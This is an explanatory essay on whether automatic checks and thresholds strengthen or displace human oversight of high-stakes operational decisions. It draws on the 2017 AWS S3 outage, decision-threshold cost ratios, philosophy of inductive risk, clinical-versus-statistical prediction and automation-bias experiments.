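# Whether automatic checks strengthen or replace human oversight of high-stakes operational decisions

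## Automatic checks and the people who oversee them

An automatic check is a fixed test that an organisation runs before an action that could do serious harm. For example, brokers' software compares an order with a maximum size, and hospital software compares a prescription with the patient's recorded allergies. People remain responsible for the action, and how checks affect their work has long been disputed. Supporters say checks help those in charge by putting the organisation's rules into a form that people can read and challenge. Critics say people stop examining an action once it passes a check, and that every limit contains a judgement that nobody revisits.

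On the morning of 28 February 2017, a member of the team behind S3, a cloud storage service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), set out to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), this person was authorized to do so and followed an established playbook, but entered one input wrongly, and the command removed more servers than intended. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers and needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 returned to normal a little over four hours after the command. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

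### Terms

The new safeguard is a deterministic check, which means it always gives the same result for the same input. The minimum capacity is its threshold, the value at which the result changes. The check enforces an invariant, a condition that must hold in every permitted state. This idea comes from program proofs. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached to each connection in a program a proposition that must be true whenever control passes there. Two years later, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare gave a rule for assertions that stay true through every repetition of a loop.

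The tool runs the check first and the removal waits for the result, so the check is also a gate. A gate must be able to block the action, but some only appear able to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, describes a gate that was supposed to require a reproducible failure before anyone changed the code. It stopped enforcing anything when a program it needed was missing from the machine.

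Gates also differ in who can override them. The person acting can override a soft block, which is a warning, but not a hard block. Hospitals call these soft stops and hard stops. According to the literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, while some hard stops open after a substantial further step, such as consulting a pharmacist. A waiver is a recorded decision by someone with authority to allow an action that breaks a limit. NASA uses the word only for documented permission that releases a project from a requirement already under formal control, and calls permission granted earlier a "deviation".

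Coverage is the share of possible errors that a check is designed to catch. A harmful action that gets through is a miss, and a block on a safe action is a false stop. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a limit of coverage: "A gate that omits a field cannot check that field." Amazon's rule checks how much capacity remains, so if an engineer removes the wrong servers but leaves every subsystem above its minimum, the command passes. Some gaps are harder to see. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of 69 automated work loops for AI agents, lists seven ways in which a gate passes work it should refuse. In one of them, a checker builds its search pattern from its own reference data and so never examines anything outside that data.

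### Five jobs of oversight

Human oversight is a looser term. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it for AI systems as deliberate human activity to reduce risk, in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They also separate the person who corrects a single output in real time from those who redesign or retrain the system to prevent future harm, and from those who enforce regulations. Sheridan, in *Automation*, an engineer's short statement about the supervision of machines in general, lists planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For fixed checks, the work comes down to five jobs, which the S3 tool can illustrate:

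- Choosing the rule. Someone decides that remaining capacity is the quantity to protect, and sets the minimum for each subsystem.
- Watching what the rule does not cover, such as the removal of the wrong servers from a subsystem with plenty to spare.
- Deciding hard cases. A repair might require taking a damaged subsystem below its minimum, and someone has to grant or refuse the waiver.
- Stopping an action that is already under way. Slower removal leaves more time for this.
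- Revising the rule. S3 had grown enormously in the years before 2017, and a minimum that suits a service of one size may be too low for a larger one.

Someone can hold the title of overseer without doing any of this. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement. The process requires the click, but the person is not overseeing anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* borrows four conditions for real oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the person can stop or change the action, can get the relevant evidence in time, is free to exercise judgement, and both intends and is prepared to do the job. Nobody has validated these conditions as a universal test, but they are useful for assessing a particular post. The level of detail a person reviews also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026)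 points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. In the S3 outage, the playbook was sound and the operator had permission, but one typed value was wrong.

### The argument that checks help

Supporters point out that people can examine a written condition more easily than an engineer's feeling that a removal looks too large. If the condition states a minimum, a colleague can object that the number is too low, a tester can try commands on either side of it, and an auditor can find out afterwards whether the rule was in force. Programmers have reasoned this way since the first computers. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) recounts a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that the programmer state "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole would follow. Hoare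 thought such assertions were the most rigorous way to document the purpose of each part of a program and the conditions for using it properly. He added that if someone moves a program to a machine that breaks one of the stated assumptions, the proof shows every place that needs changing.

Explicit rules can also be bad rules, but an audit can reveal this, which would not be possible for a rule that existed only in a supervisor's head. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested five gates for an AI agent that operates software tools, and compared every blocked call with the correct course of action. The gate on cancellation eligibility never blocked a call wrongly, and it was the only one whose removal lowered the agent's success rate. Several others stopped real violations without changing the overall result, and too many of one gate's blocks were mistaken.

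When an organisation fixes a limit in advance, everyone knows what will stop an action before anyone has a reason to want it to go ahead. The engineer does not have to persuade an impatient manager that a particular case is dangerous, and a manager who wants an exception has to ask for one openly. This benefit is strong when the check blocks the action and any waiver is recorded, but weak when the check only gives a warning that the person under pressure can dismiss alone.

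Finally, a check that handles routine errors should free people to attend to the rest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic source for much of the opposing argument, reported mixed evidence on this from research with pilots. During aircraft emergencies, pilots planned more when the autopilot was on, apparently because it left them free to think about other things. In abnormal environmental conditions, however, they reported planning in less depth with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with the conditions.

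*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran an AI system for social-science research 80 times, with human approval points and deterministic data processing each switched on or off. With both in place, 20% of runs failed. The failure rate was 35% without the approval points, 45% without the deterministic processing, and 70% without either. Each therefore seems to have prevented failures that the other did not. However, each condition had only 20 runs, and the deterministic processing was a way of computing results, which is not quite the same as a limit on an action. The failure rates alone also don't show whether the human reviewers looked less closely when the deterministic processing was in place.

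### The argument that checks replace attention

Critics argue first that people read too much into a pass. A pass means only that the action met the check's condition, but a busy person can easily take it to mean that the action is safe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* draws this distinction for AI agents, whose calls to software tools can be valid and permitted and still not do what the user wanted. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents take similar shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its unit tests, the small automatic tests that accompany it.

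If people believe that an action is safe, they have less reason to examine it. Displaced scrutiny means that people examine less because a check already exists. It is related to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid despite other available evidence, or to miss a problem that the evidence shows because the aid didn't flag it. Experiments must determine how far attention falls. The critics add that the loss grows, because people who seldom examine the work gradually lose the skill to examine it.

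Whoever sets a minimum capacity weighs the harm of an outage against the harm of a false stop, but the operator sees only a pass or a refusal. *Bounded Loops* reports that people who write gates document where their gates are too permissive but fail to notice where they are too strict, and it recommends measuring a gate against defects that its author did not write. In an example from the handbook on coding agents, a review screen showed a quality score of 950 out of 1,000 against a threshold of 850. The score was recorded accurately, but passing the threshold did not show that the score tracked the failures people cared about.

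Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed the parts of this argument about attention and skill. She wrote about process plants, with examples from cockpits. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

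Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator whose equipment has worked acceptably for a long time will not be looking. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over from the system is also hard, because skills deteriorate without use and the operator needs them most when something has already gone wrong and the plant requires unusual actions. Bainbridge also saw "an impossible task" in asking a person to judge decisions that the company gave to a computer because human judgement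 was not adequate. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's analysis applies only partly to gates. In the plants she described, a machine runs the process while a person waits. With a gate, a person usually still takes the action, as with Amazon's tool, so manual skill is less likely to fade. Her points about vigilance apply more directly, especially to a gate that rarely blocks anything and whose failure nobody would notice. She supported automatic checks, including alarms, and wanted automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. Except where operators must follow a set sequence, she preferred checking an action's effects to checking its steps, because checking effects assumes nothing about how the operator does the job. Amazon's rule on remaining capacity is a check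 on effects.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper assembles other people's findings and does not test the claim. Like Bainbridge, they still see a use for automatic checks, which they recommend for properties that require no judgement.

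### A worked example with 100 errors

The two sides disagree about what the reviewer does with the errors that an automatic check misses, even if they agree about the ones it catches. Simple arithmetic shows how much the reviewer's handling of the missed errors matters.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70 of 100 errors, so 30 get through. The organisation then adds an automatic check designed to catch 60 of the 100, and it catches 90% of those, or 54. The remaining 46 include 6 that the check should have caught and 40 that it wasn't designed to catch. The number that now get through depends on the share of these 46 that the reviewer catches.

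| Reviewer's catch rate once the gate exists | Errors the reviewer catches, of 46 | Errors that pass | Compared with 30 before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | about 32 | about 14 | better |
| 50% | 23 | 23 | better |
| 35% | about 16 | about 30 | the same |
| 20% | about 9 | about 37 | worse |
| 0% | 0 | 46 | worse |

The gate cuts the errors that pass by more than half if the reviewer works as before, but if the reviewer's catch rate falls to 20%, more errors pass than with no gate. For the gate to reduce the errors that pass, the reviewer's new catch rate must exceed 1 − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *cg*), where *r* is the reviewer's catch rate without the gate, *c* is the gate's coverage and *g* is the share of covered errors that it catches. Here that threshold is 1 − 0.30/0.46, or about 35%.

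Whether an automatic check strengthens or replaces human oversight can be measured from the errors the check misses. It strengthens oversight if the reviewer catches at least as many of those errors as the same reviewer would have caught without the check, and replaces oversight if the reviewer catches fewer.

The words "those same errors" are needed because gates tend to cover errors that are easy to specify, which may also be the ones that are easy to spot. Suppose the reviewer's original 70 consisted of 54 of the 60 covered errors and 16 of the other 40. Once the gate has removed most of the covered errors, the reviewer, just as careful as before, catches about 21 of the remaining 46, or 47%. Someone who compared this with the original 70% would wrongly conclude that the gate had displaced the reviewer's scrutiny. About 25 errors now pass, so the gain from the gate is also much smaller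 than the table's first row suggests.

A fairer test is to plant errors that the gate does not check for and compare how many the reviewer finds with the gate on and with it off. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to detect failing attention in people who supervise AI agents, though they acknowledge that this adds to workplace surveillance.

A gate that substitutes for oversight may still be an improvement. Even if the reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%, 23 errors pass, compared with 30 before. A better gate could make the reviewer unnecessary for finding errors. If it covered 80 of the 100 errors and caught 90% of those, 28 would pass with nobody reviewing. However, this count assumes that every error is equally harmful and leaves out false stops. It also covers only the reviewer's search for errors. Someone would still have to choose the gate's limits, decide on waivers and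 revise the rule when conditions changed.

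## How a threshold contains a judgement about costs

Many people who set limits never state how they weighed a miss against a false stop, but a short calculation gives the relative weight implied by the limit they chose.

### The formula

Suppose a check estimates the probability *p* that an action will cause harm. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false stop, in the same unit. If the gate lets the action through, the expected cost is *pM*. If the gate stops the action, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*, because there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the action was safe. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

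*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, so that *M* = 99*F*, the gate should stop any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The formula also gives the ratio implied by a limit *t*, which is *M*/*F* = (1 − *t*)/*t*, so a limit of 10% implies *M* = 9*F*. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, apply this reasoning to doctors' decisions. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy only when the risk of high-grade cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. When the limit is low, small changes in it imply large changes in the ratio. Lowering a limit from 5% to 1% raises the ratio from 19 to 99, while lowering it from 50% to 46% raises it only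 from 1 to about 1.2.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Because *B* and *H* are differences between outcomes, this version also accounts for the harm a correct decision can do, such as the delay caused by stopping a dangerous action. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a system that detects an irregular heart rhythm. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold for treating the rhythm as present falls from 38.1% to 21.8%. A designer who picked 50% would set the threshold too high in every case.

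If a designer never thinks about that choice, software can make it by default. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a Google program that uses a cost ratio to find the best threshold for a machine-learning model. If the user doesn't supply a ratio, the program sets it to 1.0, which treats a miss and a false stop as equally bad.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a report from a team at Facebook, suggests auditing existing systems by working backwards from their thresholds to the costs they imply, because many systems' rules came from "heuristics, inertia" and sometimes mistakes. In its hypothetical example, doctors give chemotherapy to women in risk groups where at least 25% have cancer, but to men in groups where the rate is as low as about 16%. The doctors are treating a missed cancer as three times worse than needless chemotherapy for women, but about five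 times worse for men. They may have a good reason for the difference, or they may have overestimated the men's risk.

The calculation works directly only on a limit that is a probability, and many operational limits are not. NASA's hydrogen limit is a concentration, and Citigroup's 2 billion dollar limit is a sum of money. For such limits, an auditor first has to estimate how often actions right at the limit would cause harm. A model's score between 0 and 1 needs the same estimate, as Bakalar and colleagues point out, unless someone has confirmed that events scored at 0.3, for example, happen about 30% of the time. A gate makes the estimate harder because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

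Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the formula can count the same harm twice when doctors diagnose a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. A second blood clot, for example, would then appear in both the probability and the cost. Finally, the auditor recovers the ratio that would justify the limit, which may not be a ratio anybody had in mind.

### What happens when danger is rare

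The formula does not include how common dangerous actions are, so two departments with the same costs should use the same probability limit even if dangerous actions are far more common in one of them. But rarity greatly affects what the people reviewing stopped actions experience. Suppose an organisation takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and its check stops 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones.

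| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Allowed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Of the 5,090 stops, 95 (1.9%) are correct. The check performs well on each kind of action, but there are 999 safe actions for every dangerous one, so even a small error rate on the safe ones produces far more wrong stops than correct ones.

An operator at this gate sees about 53 false stops for each correct one. In any 20 stops, there is a 69% chance that all are false. An operator who overrides every stop will be right 98% of the time, and each override pleases a colleague or customer who was waiting. The operator bears the consequences of a false stop immediately, whereas the harm from a bad override is rare and may fall on someone else. Managers are under pressure too, because if a reviewer needs ten minutes for each stop, 5,090 stops take about 850 hours, and loosening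 the limit is the obvious way to save that time.

Whether the check is worth having again depends on the cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues measure a test by its net benefit, which is the number of correct detections minus *F*/*M* times the number of false ones. For this check, the net benefit is 95 − 4,995*F*/*M*, which is positive only if a miss costs more than about 53 times as much as a false stop. Accuracy is a poor guide because the check is right about 95% of actions, while a check that never stopped anything would be right about 99.9% of them. Someone who chose the option with the highest accuracy, which is the What-If Tool's default criterion, would therefore switch the check off.

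Pressure to loosen a limit can therefore be justified or dangerous. Suppose a looser limit wrongly stops 1% of safe actions and catches 80% of dangerous ones. False stops fall from 4,995 to 999, but misses rise from 5 to 20. The organisation avoids 3,996 false stops but misses 15 more dangerous actions, which is a good exchange only if one miss does less harm than about 266 false stops. Operators are equally frustrated whether or not this is true, so their frustration can't show whether the limit should be loosened.

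A model for deciding on prostate biopsies shows the same trade-off with real patients. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compared several limits with a fixed rule already in use. With a limit of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. With a limit of 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Raising the limit thus avoided fewer than four extra biopsies for each additional cancer missed. The study suggests the higher limit for patients who care more about avoiding a biopsy, or whose life expectancy is short.

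### Can an expert leave the judgement to someone else?

Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he argued, they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever framed the question that way. He wrote that making such decisions without noticing them leaves part of scientific method "scientifically out of control".

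In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician might want to give the vaccine to children and a veterinarian might want to give it to pet monkeys, and the same evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim must therefore fail one of them. Jeffrey's solution was to tell both how probable the claim is and let each decide. Alternatively, the scientist could make a separate decision for each use.

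Rudner had anticipated the first option. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either. But he admitted that the objection was weighty, and that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which did not yet exist. His view also looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

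Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to the many uncertain choices scientists make before they have a probability to report, pointing out that an error in any of them can hurt people. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the slides and resorted to majority votes. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all harmless. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

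The choice of statistical model mattered even more. Countries that assumed dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that assumed some risk at any dose. Douglas's evidence shows that these choices change the final number, but not that the pathologists were thinking about regulation when they classified a slide. She argues that they ought to consider the consequences of error, but insists that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it.

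A follower of Jeffrey could answer that scientists should report the result under each reasonable choice. That would help, but someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable and how many to report. Hicks, Magnus and Wright argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that no formal method or general rule can remove such trade-offs, and that it is best to acknowledge them openly.

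### A gate has to say stop or go

A gate has to decide whether an action goes ahead, so Jeffrey's first option cannot work for a gate as a whole. If the gate only reported a "3% chance of harm", someone or something else would still have to make that decision. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision to act or not. A gate contains such a threshold, so it must also contain a judgement about costs.

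His second option suits gates much better. A gate usually controls one kind of action, so its designer can ask how bad a miss or a false stop would be in that setting. Problems arise when an organisation applies one limit to many different actions. A hospital that used the same warning limit for a mild skin cream and a chemotherapy drug would repeat the mistake of accepting the vaccine for children and monkeys alike.

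Jeffrey's division of labour can also operate inside the gate, with one group estimating the probability of harm and another, which has authority over the consequences, setting the limit. People can then test the estimate against what happens and argue about the limit separately. This works only if the estimate reaches the second group intact. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) warns against medical AI that reports only its most likely label, because that label can still carry the wrong risk into the next decision. Douglas's point still applies, since the first group's choices about data and borderline cases affect the estimate before the second group sees it.

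A gate can also have a third output, holding the action for a person. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, designed such a system for donated kidneys in the United States. The organisations that place kidneys normally offer each one to patients in a fixed order of priority, but a kidney that many patients refuse can deteriorate until it is unusable. The system estimates the probability that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. If that probability is below a threshold, it recommends leaving the normal order to place the kidney faster. It makes a recommendation only when a 99% confidence interval for the probability does not contain the threshold. Otherwise it defers to a person.

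On 21,574 test kidneys, the system resolved 93.5% of cases and deferred 6.5%. A more complex model stood in for the human reviewers, so the study didn't measure how well people would decide the deferred cases. The designer still makes part of the judgement by choosing the threshold, here 99%, and a stricter one would send more kidneys to reviewers. Deferring a case also does harm, because the kidney continues to deteriorate while a reviewer decides.

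### Written limits and unwritten ones

A person who decides when to act without a fixed limit still has a threshold, usually an unwritten one, though critics of fixed limits sometimes write as if there were none. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Most doctors have never put a number on either threshold.

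To measure how strictly human reviewers judged posts that might break a platform's rules, Bakalar and colleagues had to infer each group's unwritten threshold. They used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, which required a set of posts with known correct answers. Two doctors with different unwritten thresholds can treat identical patients differently for years before anyone notices. When a limit is written down, an auditor can use the formula to calculate the cost ratio it implies and ask whether the organisation really believes that ratio.

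The number alone may not be enough to show how costs were weighed, though. Djulbegovic and colleagues looked at guidelines for patients who have had a blood clot. Many of these treat a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but it is unclear how these figures were calculated. A reader can see the limits but can't tell whether anyone weighed another clot against the bleeding that treatment can cause.

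### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes the case for written rules further in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that in the most dangerous situations, people control an AI system mainly when they design it. In his example, soldiers know only that a white van may be carrying explosives. They might attack a harmless van or let a dangerous one pass, and no system can eliminate both errors. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should decide in advance how to weigh these errors, because a frightened soldier with a few seconds to decide will not weigh them consistently. If soldiers can recognise a threat from cues such as the van's movements, designers can build those cues into the system. He would still have people watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing, but would not rely on them as the main safeguard on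 each decision.

Santoro is right about the balance between errors. An organisation that leaves the cost ratio to whoever is on duty will get a different ratio on every shift. His argument is weaker on cases that nobody foresaw. He replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under stress is unlikely to do better. That may be true in the case he describes, where the person knows no more than the system. But people at the scene often know more. A soldier might recognise the driver, and an engineer might know that a sensor was replaced that morning. A designer can include a cue only after someone has thought of it, and a simple limit on one quantity leaves out nearly all such cues. Many organisations also have more time than a soldier facing a van, so they can stop and ask.

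Responsibility is also hard to assign. The Prindle Institute (2021), drawing on work by the philosopher Karaca, notes that the person who builds a machine-learning model often chooses how to weight its errors, while someone else decides whether to adopt it. After an accident, the builder can point out that the organisation chose to use the model, and the organisation can reply that it relied on an expert. The operator, who chose neither the model nor the weights, is the easiest person to blame. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro wants accountability to follow the chain of design decisions as well as the chain of command. For the armed forces, he proposes extending the existing distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to engineers and procurement officers. Until an institution does that, moving control to the design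 stage may give the most power to people who will not be held accountable for the result.

### What a limit's record should contain

Control at the design stage also requires that later readers can find out what the designers decided. The kidney study gives much of the necessary information. Its data cover 2016–2019 and 2023 to June 2025, leaving out the years that COVID-19 disrupted. It counts the loss of a usable kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the priority order, and it shows how this ratio leads to a threshold of two-thirds. An organisation that adopted the system would need to add its own names and dates. For an operational limit, the record needs at least four entries:

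- The author. This means the person who chose the limit and the person who approved it, by name and post, so that an operator who thinks it is wrong knows whom to ask.
- The data. The entry should give the period and the exclusions, explain how people classified borderline cases, and estimate how often actions at the limit would cause harm.
- The cost ratio. "A miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop" is enough, with a note on who bears each cost. If the limit came from a manufacturer or an older system and nobody chose a ratio, the entry should admit it and give the ratio that the limit implies.
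- The review date. Pollack and colleagues warn that guidelines go out of date as research and policy change, so the entry should also list events that would bring the review forward, such as a new type of equipment or a sharp rise in overrides.

The reviewer will need evidence about both kinds of error. Misses are usually noticed because they cause harm, but a false stop looks the same as a correct one unless someone investigates. Someone should therefore examine a random sample of the blocked actions between reviews and record how many were safe.

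## Experiments on fixed rules, human judgement and attention

Santoro's argument depends on the claim that rules written in advance produce better decisions than a person's judgement on the spot. Psychologists were testing this idea on predictions about people by the early 1950s. Other researchers later measured how closely people pay attention to instruments that a machine is also monitoring.

### Does a formula predict better than an expert?

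In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting from the same facts. An expert can think the facts over and form an opinion, which is the clinical method, or a formula can combine them, which is the statistical method. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formula did at least as well in almost all of them. Grove and Meehl (1996) found the same pattern in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

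*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Meehl put these exceptions at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The usual result was therefore a modest advantage for the formula or a near tie.

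These studies compare ways of combining facts, so they don't show that a machine is better at gathering them. Grove and Meehl count interviewers' ratings among the data that a formula can use, so someone may still have to meet the patient. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to defer to a formula that a clever child could use, but they concede that finding the formula takes expertise.

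The formulas also had to predict outcomes that researchers could check. Many operational limits have never been tested this way, and a number that an engineer copied from an older system may be no better than the opinion it replaced. Meehl's evidence only weakly supports a gate unless someone has compared its limit with actual outcomes.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. The psychologist should overrule the formula because it does not account for broken legs. Call workers in Pennsylvania did something similar when they rejected incorrect child-protection scores.

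According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl replied that a broken leg is unusually good evidence because anyone can confirm it and it nearly always keeps people at home. Mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence. More often they have an impression that a patient is different, and if they act on every such impression, they will overrule the formula too often.

Overruling a formula on yes-or-no cases improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled verdicts were wrong. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrules it in 20. If the expert has no special ability to spot the formula's mistakes, about 4 of those 20 verdicts were wrong, so the expert corrects 4 and spoils 16, which lowers the total from 80 to 68. To break even, the expert has to catch 10 of the formula's 20 mistakes in those 20 cases. An engineer who knows that a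 colleague replaced a faulty sensor that morning might manage this, but one with only a vague feeling of unease probably wouldn't.

A gate against rare dangers is different because most of its stops are false alarms. An operator who overrules every stop will nearly always be right, but will also release every dangerous action that the gate caught. Grove and colleagues compared accuracy, which would hide that harm.

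Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) suggest in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They describe an experiment in which people did several tasks with the same kind of AI help. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's predictions were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%.

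Their pooled results fit this explanation. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were stronger.

The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the evidence to cover generative AI. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and found 420 eligible papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The team did only small checks of the agents' work.

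Neither analysis is about gates. The 2026 one excludes rule-based aids, and in most of the decision tasks in the 2024 one, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same case. A gate instead divides the work, settling the conditions it covers and leaving the rest to a person. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to establish a benefit. By 2026 there were more such experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. They warn that those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

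### What people notice when an aid is silent

Dividing work between a person and an automatic system helps only if the person does their part. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the task in detail.

Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. Meanwhile, they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. The eight trials included 100 such events and lasted just over an hour in total. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and the gauges were always right.

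The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that had no prompt, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

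The events on which the aid was silent are the closer match to a gate, because a reviewer who sees that an action has passed is in much the same position as a student who hears nothing from the aid. Comparing the same events with and without the aid also measures fairly directly how much the aid displaced the students' own scrutiny.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid was correct, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would increase the number of correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit one missed warning could matter more than a hundred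 routine responses.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, believing it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. It seems people can doubt a machine and still stop checking. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid also didn't free the students' attention for other work. Those who had it tracked the target no better than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult. They apparently didn't use the time saved to look for other problems, as supporters of automatic checks hope people will.

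Many other researchers have found automation bias. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction, and concluded that the effect was robust, according to a summary by the website Ethical Psychology (2026). There is less research on newer AI systems at work. Romeo and Conti (2025) called it limited in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, which reviewed 35 studies.

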